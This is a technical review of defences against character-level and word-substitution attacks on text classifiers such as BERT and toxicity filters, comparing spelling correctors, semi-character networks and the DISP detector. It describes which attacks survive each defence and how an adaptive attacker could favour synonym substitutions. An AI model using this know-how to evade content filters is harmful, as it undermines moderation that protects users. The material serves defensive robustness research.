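These results are worse than the 94.9% might suggest. Wilcox-O'Hearn attributes the drop to the number of opportunities for mistakes. If one correct word in 20 is less probable than some word one edit away, a typical correct sentence contains at least one word that a corrector could wrongly change. When only one word in 200 is wrong, an aggressive corrector might raise nine false alarms for each error it finds.

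Many of the false alarms involved names, with "Riddle" becoming "Middle" and "Beatty" becoming "Beauty". In an article about jet engines, the program repeatedly changed "engines" to "engine", although "engines" appeared 79 times. It also changed "billion" to "million", a mistake that no amount of context may prevent if the reader has to know the facts. Jurafsky and Martin describe two common safeguards. One is a list of items that the corrector may never change, such as numbers. The other is an extra margin θ, so that the program replaces x with w only if

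log P(w | x) − log P(x | x) > θ

In the "bets" example, "best" scored about 25 times higher than the typed word. Requiring a tenfold margin would allow that correction, but requiring a hundredfold margin would block it.

The corrector does better in the right-hand columns, which apply to an attack that changes one word in 20. But most of the texts a filter checks have not been attacked, and they are closer to the left-hand columns. At the middle setting, the left-hand figures imply up to five wrong changes per 1,000 words, or about one in every 200-word review.

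Wilcox-O'Hearn also makes a point that applies directly to "way". These systems detect errors only as a by-product of correction, since they flag a word only when they have a better candidate. They can therefore miss a word that any reader would find absurd. Wilcox-O'Hearn proposed first checking whether a text is less probable than normal text should be, and in 2014 knew of nobody who had tried this. Such a check would at least flag "at its way", though a sentence about a racer and a finish line would probably pass.

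All these tests used artificial errors, which critics say can be unrealistically easy to spot. Wilcox-O'Hearn replies that how easy an error is to spot depends on the models available, so researchers should keep changing how they generate errors to find the kinds that current models miss. Someone building an adaptive attack searches for errors in much the same way.

### Confusion sets

Restricting the corrector to familiar mistakes can reduce false alarms. Golding and Roth (1999), in *A Winnow-Based Approach to Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, used confusion sets such as {hear, here}. They took most of the sets from the Random House dictionary's list of commonly confused words, which are mainly words that sound alike, and added a few for grammatical and typing errors. Whenever either word of a pair appears, their program uses the context to decide which one the writer meant.

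Confusion sets turn correction into a classification problem. For each set, the program learns which nearby words tend to accompany each member. It uses Winnow, a learning algorithm that gives every clue a weight and multiplies the weights up or down after a wrong guess, so uninformative clues soon lose influence. This kind of classifier can use clues beyond the two words on each side that a trigram model uses. It also leaves most of the text alone, because most words belong to no confusion set.

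A corrector that uses confusion sets can't find any error outside those sets. After the Deadline (2010), which made a proofreading program that used confusion sets, compared the program with three other checkers on errors from dyslexic writers.

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Word 2007, Windows | 90.0% | 40.8% |
| After the Deadline | 89.4% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Word 2008, Mac | 79.7% | 17.7% |
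| Mac OS X spelling and grammar checker | 88.5% | 9.3% |

The errors were people's own mistakes rather than random replacements, which makes the test more realistic than most in this field, though it came from a company with a product in the table. Precision was high throughout, but even the best checker missed about six errors in ten. Every error outside After the Deadline's confusion sets automatically counted against its recall.

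Graeme Hirst of the University of Toronto also tested Word 2007's contextual checker, on 1,400 examples, and found high precision. In a blog post about his evaluation, *An academic evaluation of the Office 2007 contextual spelling checker*, Microsoft's developers wondered how aggressively they should pursue recall. Caution makes sense in a word processor, where false alarms annoy people who have made no mistake. Recall matters more in a spam filter, because an attacker can learn which words the checker never flags and use those.

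The method depends on the words in a confusion set appearing in different contexts. "Here" and "hear" appear in quite different phrases, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart. A defender could also build confusion sets from synonyms, such as {film, movie}, but those two words share most of their contexts. The better the synonym, the harder it is to infer from context which word the writer chose.

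### Relatedness of meaning

An earlier method by Hirst and Budanitsky (2005), described in *Correcting real-word spelling errors by restoring lexical cohesion*, could check almost any content word. It relied on the fact that words in a coherent text tend to be related in meaning, while a mistyped word is usually unrelated to the words around it. They measured relatedness with WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges those sets in a hierarchy.

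Their program skips names and very common words. It then accepts a word if it occurs more than once in the text, belongs to a known phrase, or is related in meaning to another word nearby. If a word fails all three tests, the program tries its one-edit variants and alerts the user if one of them passes. In one newspaper article, politicians "disguise their intension as a funding 'moratorium'". "Intension" was unrelated to anything nearby, but "intention" was related to "reason", "policy" and "vote", so the program suggested it.

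The measure of relatedness rests on how much information a concept carries. A concept c with probability p(c) has information content IC(c) = −log p(c), so rare concepts carry more information than common ones. If s is the most specific concept that covers both c₁ and c₂, the distance between them is

distance(c₁, c₂) = IC(c₁) + IC(c₂) − 2 × IC(s)

The most specific concept shared by "number" and "limit" is "magnitude", and the distance between the two words is 9.16 + 9.98 − 2 × 4.74, or about 9.67. Hirst and Budanitsky set the cut-off between related and unrelated words using the judgements of 51 people on 65 word pairs.

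Under this formula, two words in the same WordNet synonym set, such as "film" and "movie", are at distance zero from each other and, in the sense they share, at the same distance from every other word in the text. If an attacker replaces one with the other, the measure gives the program no reason to flag the new word, or to prefer the old one if it is suggested as a correction. Looser synonyms are also likely to pass if they are clearly related to other words in the text, as "racer" is to "finish line".

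Hirst and Budanitsky tested the program on 500 *Wall Street Journal* articles in which they had replaced 1,408 words with one-edit variants. When it looked for related words only within the same paragraph, it detected 49.8% of the errors with 18.4% precision. When it searched the whole article, precision rose to 24.7% but recall dropped to 23.1%, because a longer text is more likely to contain a word that happens to be related to the wrong one. Flagging words at random would have given about 1.3% on both measures. The program's suggestions included the right word for 92% to 97.4% of the detected errors, depending on the search range.

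Much of the precision came from checking spelling variants. Only 6.4% of the words with no related word in their paragraph were errors. Requiring a one-edit variant that fitted better raised this to 18.4%, while recall fell by less than four percentage points. A word substitution usually has no such variant, so a defence based on relatedness alone would have a precision of only 6.4%, or about 15 false suspects for every error.

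The false alarms show that good writing contains many words unrelated to its topic. In an article about banking, for example, the program suggested replacing "fox" with "box" in the phrase "a fox in the henhouse". Hirst and Budanitsky argue that users of ordinary spell checkers tolerate a precision of 25% or less because they can reject bad suggestions. That is plausible for someone editing a letter, but an automatic defence has no user to reject "box" before the text reaches the classifier.

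The trigram method, which uses counts of neighbouring words, did better on the same collection of articles than the relatedness method, which uses a hierarchy of meanings. Islam and Inkpen list detection figures of 54.4% recall and 52.8% precision for the trigram method, compared with 30.6% and 22.5% for the relatedness method with a mid-sized search range. Hirst's own research page at the University of Toronto, *Intelligent spelling correction*, also describes the revised trigram method as superior.

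### Phrase counts from the web

Flagging phrases that don't appear in a corpus produces many false alarms, because people constantly write new three-word sequences, even in newspapers. Verberne (2002) treated every three-word sequence found in the British National Corpus as correct and every other sequence as a likely error. *Real-Word Spelling Correction using Google Web 1T n-gram with Backoff* reports that a test of this method on 7,100 words containing 31 errors gave a recall of 33% and a precision of 5%, or about ten errors corrected and some 190 bad suggestions.

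Islam and Inkpen used a much larger collection, Google's counts of word sequences up to five words long from the web. They gave their program the position of each error, so it had only to choose a correction. It looks up five-word phrases that differ from the text only at the wrong word, and keeps those that are more frequent on the web than the phrase as typed. It then discards any candidate whose spelling similarity to the typed word, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 or less. The remaining candidates receive the score

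weight = 0.5 × spelling similarity + 0.5 × relative frequency

where relative frequency is the count of the candidate's phrase divided by the highest count among all the candidates. If the program finds no usable five-word phrases, it tries four words, then three, then two.

On the *Wall Street Journal* errors, five-word phrases alone gave a precision of 96% but a recall of only 34%, because most of the phrases were too rare even in web text. Adding shorter phrases gave a precision of 91% and a recall of 88%. Of the 1,391 errors, the program then corrected 1,222, changed 121 to another wrong word and made no suggestion for 48. The trigram method scored far lower, but it had to find the errors first, and it also repaired about 90% of those it found. Islam and Inkpen acknowledge that the errors it missed are probably harder to correct as well.

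The program could correct "mend his fencers" to "mend his fences", because the first phrase is odd and the second is common. It missed the error in a sentence beginning "I trust that the contract between the American", where the writer had meant "contrast". Those words read naturally, and the error was hard to correct even for a program that was given its location. A fluent word substitution would cause the same difficulty. The program also rejects replacements whose spelling is too different from the word in the text. If an attacker changed "at its best" to "at its way", the program would reject "best", however common the original phrase is, because "best" and "way" share no letters and so have a similarity of 0.

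### A context-aware checker against an attack

These results suggest that a corrector of this type will do little against substituted words, and one attack paper tested this directly. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) presented an attack that chooses among five edits for each important word. Four change the word's characters by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a letter with a similar-looking or neighbouring one. The fifth replaces the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings.

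Li and colleagues ran the attacked texts through a context-aware spell-checking service from Microsoft Azure. In both film reviews and online comments, it corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, the lowest rate for any of the five types of edit. This is the most direct evidence here about word substitutions, because Li and colleagues counted them separately.

They also measured how often the attack still fooled five systems that detect abusive comments. One was Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity.

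| System under attack | Attack success without the checker | Attack success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| IBM classifier | 61.8% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% |

The checker cut the attack's success rate against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%, so more than half the successful attacks still worked, whereas it stopped about three-quarters of those against IBM's classifier. These percentages cover all five kinds of edit together, and the attack used word substitution least, so synonyms alone may not explain the surviving attacks. The checker also missed many letter edits. On the comments, it corrected fewer than 40% of the letter swaps in the attacks on Perspective and Aylien. Li and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected word substitutions partly explain why their attack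 survived the checker better than DeepWordBug, which succeeded against Perspective only 16.5% of the time with the checker in place.

Despite the low correction rate, some of the substitutes would look wrong to an ordinary reader. In one example, the attack changed "hell" to "helled", which few dictionaries would list, and in another it changed "sexual relations" to "sexual-intercourse relations". Others were more natural, such as "silly" for "foolish" and "terribly" for "awfully". The overall rate doesn't show how well the checker handled each kind.

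People reading the attacked texts often overlooked the changes. Li and colleagues paid online volunteers to label 500 original and 500 attacked texts and to mark anything that looked wrong. The readers gave the original label to 94.9% of the attacked texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They noticed about 30% of the added edits, and word substitutions were the hardest kind to spot. Some of these substitutes may look worse when quoted alone than they did within a long review.

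An attacker who knew about the checker could also do more than the experiment shows. Li and colleagues observe that such an attacker could use more word substitutions, which the checker hardly ever corrects.

### Neural correctors and over-correction

Some later correctors used neural networks, which can take in much more of the sentence than three-word counts can. In *NeuSpell*, Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020) compared ten correctors on natural misspellings, mostly from essays by people learning English. The largest test set had nearly 70,000 misspellings in about 63,000 sentences. One corrector used BERT, a masked language model already trained on a large amount of text.

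The benefit of context was clearest in sentences with an ambiguous misspelling, such as "whitch" for "witch" or "which". A corrector that ignores context can get at most half of the 322 such sentences right. BERT corrected 72.1% of them, and the commercial writing assistant Grammarly 71.4%. But "whitch" is a non-word error, which a dictionary can detect, so these results show how well the correctors choose a replacement and give little indication of how often they would notice a real-word error such as "bets".

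The same tests do give some idea of over-correction. In the largest set, 6.8% of the words were misspelled, so a program that changed nothing would leave 93.2% correct. Jayanthi and colleagues report the share of misspellings each program fixed and the share of all words that were correct afterwards. Subtracting the misspellings a program left unfixed from all the words that were wrong afterwards gives an estimate of how many correct words it spoiled.

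| Corrector | Misspellings fixed | All words correct afterwards | Correct words spoiled, as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| JamSpell (trigram model) | 68.9% | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Neural corrector with ELMo word vectors added at its output | 78.5% | 98.0% | 0.5% |
| BERT | 79.1% | 93.4% | 5.2% |

BERT fixed the most misspellings of the three, but by this estimate it also introduced errors in about one word in 19, leaving the text barely more accurate than before. The ELMo version fixed almost as many misspellings and introduced about a tenth as many errors, so using more context does not inevitably lead to over-correction. The amount of over-correction also varies with the text. On a smaller collection of learners' essays, BERT introduced errors in only about 1.2% of words by the same calculation.

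These programs date from 2020 and are much smaller than current large language models, which can use far more context and knowledge of the world. The results therefore don't show how often a current model would find a real-word error, or how often it would change a word that was already right. A test of this would need natural real-word errors at a realistic rate, with most sentences containing none, and would have to count every unnecessary change. To evaluate a defence, it would also have to include fluent substitutions, since a model that corrects "bets" perfectly may still leave "racer" unchanged because it fits the sentence.

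## Neural correctors that predict every word again

The neural correctors that Jayanthi and colleagues compared read the whole sentence and predict a word for every position, whether or not the typed word is valid. They can therefore consider changing "bets", which Alshemali and Kalita's corrector never did because the word passed its dictionary test. But whether they undo a synonym substitution depends on how they were trained to handle correctly spelled words.

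### The semi-character network

*Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design that Pruthi and colleagues later turned into a defence. The scrambled title refers to people's ability to read words whose inner letters are jumbled. The network imitates this ability by receiving each word in three parts: its first letter, its last letter, and a count of the letters in between that ignores their order.

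| Word | First letter | Inner letters, unordered | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| beautiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| beuatiful | b | a, e, f, i, t, u, u | l |
| downbeat | d | a, b, e, n, o, w | t |
| dwnbeat | d | a, b, e, n, w | t |
| diary | d | a, i, r | y |
| dairy | d | a, i, r | y |

"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input, so swapping inner letters has no effect on the network. "Diary" and "dairy" also produce the same input, so the network can distinguish them only by the surrounding words.

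These encodings enter a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries information from each word to the next. Half of the network reads the sentence forwards and the other half reads it backwards, so the prediction at each position draws on the words before and after it. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary, and the corrector picks the most probable word.

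Pruthi and colleagues trained the network to recover the original words of film reviews from randomly edited versions. The edits were inner-letter swaps, deletions, insertions, and replacements by a neighbouring key. The researchers limited the vocabulary to 10,000 words because a network predicts words more accurately when it has fewer to choose from. For any other word, the network can output only a marker meaning "unknown", so the corrector needs a fallback.

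They tried three fallbacks for words outside the corrector's vocabulary. Suppose a review contains "relntless" and the vocabulary lacks "relentless". The pass-through fallback sends "relntless" to the classifier unchanged. The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", a word that is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. The background fallback uses a second network, trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, which may recover "relentless".

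### Results on film reviews

Pruthi and colleagues put each version in front of a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their attacker tried every permitted one-letter edit until the label changed. A single edit per review cut accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Human readers still assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

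The table compares the three fallbacks with the proofreading program After the Deadline, the best free corrector they found. The second column gives the share of words each corrector got wrong when random edits had damaged nearly every word of four letters or more. The other columns give BERT's accuracy.

| Corrector | Words wrong | No attack | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
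| none | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| network, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| network, background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| network, neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral fallback raised accuracy to 75.0%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. With adversarial training, accuracy was only 47.0% after one edit, and after two edits it was lower than with no defence. Pruthi and colleagues found that the retrained classifiers did not generalise to attacks on words that did not appear in training.

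The defence works best against swaps, as expected from its encoding. A swap chosen by the attacker reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 64.1%, but with the neutral fallback accuracy was 88.3%, the same as without an attack. The same defence reached 78.0% against insertions, which change the letter counts.

### Why the most accurate recogniser was not the most robust

The background version got far fewer words wrong than the neutral version, yet it protected BERT slightly less well. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity, which measures how many different classifier inputs an attacker can produce through the corrector. They took one random word in each sentence s, made all n permitted edits to it, and ran the resulting sentences through the corrector. If u(s) is the number of distinct inputs that then reach the classifier, the sensitivity is

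S = average over s of ( u(s) ÷ n )

Suppose an attacker can edit a word in 100 ways. Corrector A restores the word in 95 cases and produces five different wrong words in the rest, so it has six distinct outputs and a sensitivity of 6%. Corrector B restores the word in only 80 cases and outputs "a" in the other 20, so its sensitivity is 2%. B makes four times as many mistakes, but they all produce the same harmless word. Against A, the attacker can try five wrong words and needs only one that misleads the classifier. The error rate doesn't reflect this risk because it averages over all the edits, and the attacker can choose the most damaging one.

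With BERT, a classifier that reads fragments of words, sensitivity was 30.3% for pass-through, 14.7% for the background version and 11.3% for the neutral version. Restored accuracy rises in the same order. But the neutral version leads the background version by only two points after one edit and half a point after two, so the BERT results alone would be weak support for the explanation. A simpler classifier that reads whole words gives better evidence. With that classifier, accuracy after one edit was 59.6% for the background version and 63.2% for both of the others, although they recognised fewer words correctly. Pass-through does well here because the classifier treats all unknown strings alike, which lowers pass-through's sensitivity to that of the neutral version.

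Sensitivity can be compared only between correctors tested on the same kind of edit. Its minimum is 1/n, which is higher for swaps because n is small when a word has few pairs of neighbouring inner letters. The neutral version therefore scores higher on swaps (17.5%), which cannot hurt it, than on insertions (0.8%), which can hurt it. Low sensitivity is also worthless by itself, since a corrector that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity but remove all the information needed for classification.

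### The cost on clean text

Replacing unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on unattacked film reviews by only two points. It did more harm in paraphrase detection, where the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 unattacked sentence pairs, the neutral version reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelled names. Two sentences that differ only in who did something can look like paraphrases once both names have become "a".

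The pass-through version kept the full 89.0% accuracy on the same pairs. After two chosen edits, it scored 81.5%, two sentence pairs behind the neutral version's 82.5%, while undefended BERT fell to 31.0%. Pass-through is the better choice for this task, so a developer needs to know what the classifier does before choosing a fallback.

Nguyen and Chen (2023) give an example in *FiRo* of how much a small vocabulary can erase. In a sentence reporting that Alex Trebek, host of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, is recovering from a minor heart attack, a semi-character corrector replaced both his names, the show's title and the word "recovering" with unknown-word markers. They also tested the corrector on typos that programmers had made on GitHub, a code-sharing site. With pass-through, its precision was 30.6% and its recall 29.8%. When it left the markers in the text, precision dropped to 7.6%. Their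 own corrector, FiRo, has a vocabulary of 100,000 words but considers only those within one edit of the typed word. Its precision was 51.4% and its recall 46.3%.

### Stronger letter attacks

The original results also depend on how much the attacker may change. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allowed one inner-letter edit in every word instead of in one or two words per text. Across six classification tasks, BERT with the neutral version of the corrector averaged 35.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.6% for undefended BERT. However, the corrector lowered average accuracy on clean text from 86.2% to 78.2%.

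Their alternative reduces sensitivity much further. It groups words that share possible typos and gives the classifier one code for each group. On two-thirds of the film reviews, no combination of permitted typos could change the coded text. A review usually has few enough possible codings to check them all, so Jones and colleagues could calculate the true worst-case accuracy, which averaged 71.3%. Accuracy on unaltered text was 76.1%, about two points below the corrector's. The method ignores context, which suggests that limiting the attacker's options mattered more here than guessing the intended word.

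Both defences rely on the first and last letters staying intact. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked BERT protected by the semi-character corrector. They succeeded on 70.3% of texts under the original limits and on 100% without them.

### What happens to a valid substitute

All these attacks change letters, and so do the errors in the training data, so training teaches the network to copy a correctly spelled word. Swapping a word's inner letters leaves its encoding unchanged, so each training pair made by a swap teaches the network to output the word whose encoding it received. Jayanthi and colleagues taught their correctors to copy in a more direct way. They misspelled about 20% of the words in 1.6 million sentences and labelled each of the others with itself.

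When an attacker changes "runner" to "racer", the network will probably output "racer" if that word is in its vocabulary. It receives the first letter "r", the last letter "r" and the inner letters "a", "c" and "e", a combination that would almost always have gone with "racer" in training. No single-letter edit turns "runner" into "racer", so the network has no training examples that would teach it to reverse the change. Context doesn't help either, because both words fit.

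The network can learn to correct some real-word errors made by letter edits. Inserting an "a" into "best" gives "beast", so the training data can contain "beast" both as a damaged "best" and as itself, and the network can use the context to choose between them. It is less likely to correct "bets" to "best". Training edits never change the last letter, so they never turn "best" into "bets", and the network is more likely to have learned "bets" as a damaged "beats" or "belts".

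The neutral fallback may help with rare substitutes, but it does nothing about common words such as "way". If "aggrandize" is outside the 10,000-word vocabulary, the fallback turns "moviemaking at its aggrandize" into "moviemaking at its a". This removes a word that may have been misleading the classifier, though it doesn't restore "best". The rest of the review may then be enough for the classifier to choose the right label.

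Pruthi and colleagues tested only letter edits, so their 75.0% figure is not evidence about these substitutions. To learn to undo substitutions, a network would need training pairs that contain them. Zhou and colleagues took this approach with DISP.

### Adding a language model

A pretrained language model gives a corrector much more information about which words fit a sentence. Jayanthi and colleagues gave the semi-character network vectors from ELMo or BERT, which represent each word in its context. They attached the vectors either to the letter encoding or to the recurrent network's output. The network still makes a single prediction per word, without scoring spelling and context separately.

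They tested the version with ELMo vectors at the input against the letter attacks that Pruthi and colleagues used, with the simpler classifiers rather than BERT. The table compares it with two versions of the original network under a mixture of all four kinds of edit. Each cell gives accuracy after one edit, then after two.

| Classifier reads | Original, pass-through | Original, neutral word | With ELMo vectors |
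|---|---|---|---|
| whole words | 63.2% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 54.0% | 64.0% / 58.0% |
| single letters | 51.6% / 39.8% | 55.2% / 48.4% | 51.5% / 41.0% |
| both | 61.5% / 56.5% | 61.5% / 55.5% | 64.0% / 54.5% |

Jayanthi and colleagues compared their corrector only with the pass-through version and beat it in most cases. With the character-level classifier, the neutral version does better than both, by more than seven points after two edits. Better context helped less there than a cruder fallback that gave the attacker fewer options. The test included no word substitutions.

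Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, kept spelling and context apart and multiplied them, much as the noisy-channel rule does. Their system first measures the edit distance d from the typed string to the words and word fragments in BERT's dictionary. It then hides one position at a time, asks BERT for the probability of each candidate there, and combines the two:

score(w) = e^(−d) × P(w | context)

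BERT receives each of the other positions as a weighted mixture of that position's candidates, so a sentence with several damaged words can improve gradually over repeated passes. The system uses a second language model, GPT, to choose between different ways of dividing the text into words.

This formula has no fixed limit on edit distance, so "best" can still outscore "way". Each extra edit divides a candidate's score by e, or about 2.7, so the four edits between "way" and "best" divide the score of "best" by about 55. "Best" would still score higher if BERT rated it more than 55 times as probable as "way" after "moviemaking at its", which is quite possible. "Runner" is three edits from "racer" and would need to be about 20 times as probable, which is unlikely when both words fit. These thresholds are only illustrative, because Keller and colleagues also adjust the weight given to BERT's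 scores.

Keller and colleagues measured how well BERT-Defense restored 400 sentences after ten kinds of attack, including missing spaces, phonetic spellings and letters replaced by lookalikes. They did not test synonyms or any classifier. One of the attacks uses people's natural typos and can produce valid words, as when "A man is driving a car" becomes "A wan his driving as car". After this attack, BERT-Defense's output was on average 3.4 letter edits from the original sentence, compared with 4.9 for a simple spell checker and 7.6 for the semi-character corrector. These averages include both valid words and misspellings, so they are only indirect evidence about real-word errors.

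In one of their examples, an attack turned "running in some grass" into "running income grass". The semi-character corrector kept the valid word "income", while BERT-Defense changed it to "into", which made the sentence plausible but didn't restore the original. On heavily damaged text, this tendency to substitute plausible words produces fluent sentences that have little to do with what the writer meant, with nothing to help a classifier detect the error. BERT-Defense also introduced some errors into clean sentences, though fewer than the semi-character corrector did. It took about eight seconds per sentence, compared with a tenth of a second for the semi-character corrector.

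### Current language models

Much of the recent research measures how well language models read misspelled text without a corrector. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a test that added typos at up to 16 places in examples each model had answered correctly. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which GPT-4, released in 2023, was the most resistant model and came close to human readers. Typos seem to do more harm in reasoning tasks, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites work in which a few typos substantially reduced performance.

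A model that resists ordinary typos can still be misled by typos an attacker chooses. Abad Rocamora and colleagues misled a small version of Llama 2, another 2023 model, on 94% to 97% of texts in three tasks, with about two letter edits per text on average.

A search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that put a word-by-word corrector in front of a current model, and older results are a poor guide to how one would perform. If a model already reads "beuatiful" correctly, a corrector can add little against that attack, but any mistakes the corrector makes with names and rare words will still reach the model.

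## Detecting substituted words with a masked language model

A word-by-word corrector tends to keep "racer" because it receives the word's letters, which a masked language model doesn't need. If a program hides the last word of "Old-form moviemaking at its way", the model uses the rest of the sentence to give every word in its vocabulary a probability, and "best" should be far more probable than "way". The four edits between the two words don't matter because the model never receives the hidden word's spelling. This removes the limit on edit distance that made the dictionary checkers fail, but the defender still has to decide which words to hide.

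### How DISP works

Zhou and colleagues built DISP, which was the first detector of adversarial text according to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*. DISP uses two BERT-based networks.

The first network, the discriminator, labels every token (a word or a fragment of one) as changed or unchanged. BERT turns token i into a vector Tᵢ that reflects both the token and the text around it. The discriminator then calculates a score for each label c,

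score(c) = w_c · Tᵢ + b_c

where the weights w_c and the constant b_c come from training, and it picks the label with the higher score. Its training texts contain random letter edits and word substitutions of the kinds used in the tests. It can therefore learn what these attacks' replacements look like, which may not help against a different attack. *RTD-Guard* makes this criticism of detectors trained on attacked texts in general.

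The second network, the embedding estimator, finds a replacement for each flagged token. It takes the two tokens on either side, leaves a blank in the middle, and has BERT produce a vector for the blank. A matrix W converts this vector into a 300-number estimate of the missing word's embedding:

eᵢ = Tᵢ W

The network trains on five-token stretches of text to minimise the squared distance between its estimate and the true embedding. DISP then finds the word whose stored embedding is closest to eᵢ and inserts it.

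DISP predicts an embedding rather than the exact word because exact prediction requires a lot of varied training text, and Zhou and colleagues needed only a word of similar meaning. In one of their examples, an attack misspells "original" in a sentence calling a director "a very original artist". DISP replaces the misspelled word with "imaginative", and the classifier still labels the sentence positive.

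### Results against word substitutions

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (extracts averaging 19 words) and IMDb (whole reviews averaging 262 words). The main tests changed one word per text, chosen from 50 tries. The table compares DISP with a spelling corrector on three kinds of edit. A "neighbour" is one of the ten words closest to the original in a set of embeddings.

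| Data and edit | F1, spelling corrector | F1, DISP | After-attack accuracy | Restored, spelling corrector | Restored, DISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, letter inserted | 65.9% | 92.8% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| SST-2, random word | 16.7% | 73.3% | 53.9% | 59.9% | 77.7% |
| SST-2, neighbour | 15.5% | 51.5% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| IMDb, letter inserted | 8.2% | 65.2% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
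| IMDb, random word | 1.6% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 87.0% | 92.8% |
| IMDb, neighbour | 1.2% | 20.4% | 86.2% | 87.5% | 93.5% |

The spelling corrector detects few word substitutions, as expected. DISP does much better, especially with random words, which are usually unrelated to the sentence. On SST-2, it raises accuracy after neighbour substitutions from 65.6% to 77.8%, compared with 92.3% without an attack. It doesn't lower accuracy on unattacked SST-2 texts, and lowers it by about half a point on unattacked IMDb texts.

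On SST-2, DISP detects words with inserted letters more accurately than the spelling corrector but repairs them less well, because it hides the misspelled word and so loses the letters that would identify it. Running the spelling corrector first and then DISP raised the average accuracy over all attacks on SST-2 from 80.8% to 85.0%. On IMDb, the same combination scored 90.9%, below DISP's 93.1%, because the spelling corrector changed too many correct words.

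To measure how much the choice of replacement matters, Zhou and colleagues restored the original word wherever the discriminator had flagged a changed one. For neighbour substitutions on SST-2, this raised accuracy only from 77.8% to 79.2%, which supports their assumption about words of similar meaning. False alarms do no harm in this test because the original word is already in place, so the remaining gap of 13 points must come almost entirely from substitutions that the discriminator missed. Better detection would therefore help DISP far more than better replacements. The discriminator caught 55% of the neighbour substitutions, and restoring the originals recovered 51% of the lost accuracy. For random words, the figures are 65% and 67%.

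Retraining the classifier on attacked texts worked nearly as well as DISP against neighbour substitutions, with an accuracy of 76.8%. With 1,821 test texts, chance could produce a one-point difference. DISP avoids that retraining and does not need the classifier's own training texts. A version trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 also scored 76.8% against these substitutions. Both collections contain film reviews, so the result gives little evidence of how well DISP would work on other subjects.

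Zhou and colleagues also attacked a classifier that judges whether sentences are acceptable English. Neighbour substitutions cut its accuracy from 85.2% to 8.2%, and DISP raised it to 51.1%. These results are harder to interpret because a substitution can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so some of the answers counted as errors were probably correct.

### High accuracy with poor detection

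The IMDb results are puzzling because DISP finds only about a fifth of the words changed by neighbour substitutions, yet it restores accuracy to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% without an attack. It flags roughly one word per review, and four out of five flagged words were not substituted.

The length of the reviews probably explains the poor detection. In IMDb the discriminator has to find one changed word among 262, and a network trained on such texts learns to flag words only when the evidence is strong. The precision and recall figures imply that it wrongly flags about 3% of the unchanged words in SST-2 but only 0.3% in IMDb. At the higher rate, it would raise eight or nine false alarms in every IMDb review. Requiring stronger evidence also makes it miss more real edits. Its recall on inserted letters drops from 89% in SST-2 to 51% in IMDb, although misspellings are no subtler in long reviews.

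The high accuracy is partly due to a weak attack. Changing one word in 262 lowered accuracy by only eight points, so most reviews needed no repair. But DISP recovered seven of those eight points, far more than would be expected from a recall of one fifth. Zhou and colleagues attribute its steady results on IMDb to the richer context in long reviews, which they say helps it recover words. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the design, because the estimator uses only two tokens on each side, however long the review is. Its average error in estimating embeddings was also more than twice as large on IMDb as on SST-2.

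DISP may happen to detect the substitutions that reduce accuracy. This is possible because it detects the substitution in about 21% of reviews, and only about 8% need repair. On SST-2, however, the share of lost accuracy recovered roughly matched the share of substitutions detected, with no sign that harmful substitutions were easier to detect.

DISP's mistaken changes may also help. Changing one word can make the classifier mislabel a long review only if it was already close to undecided, and another small change might restore the correct label. The spelling corrector's results offer some support for this. It flagged about 21 words per review and found only 14% of the neighbour substitutions, but it narrowed the gap between attacked and unattacked accuracy from 8.2 points to 4.4.

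Later experiments also found that classifiers are sensitive to small changes in attacked texts. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid each word of a news text in turn, filled the gap with a masked language model's three best suggestions, and ran the classifier on each result. For about 54% of the words in texts attacked with TextFooler, at least one of the three suggestions changed the classifier's label. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) measured how far hiding a word moves the classifier's internal representation of a text. Hiding random words moved the representations of attacked texts 1.88 times as far as those of unattacked texts, and hiding the most influential words gave almost the same ratio.

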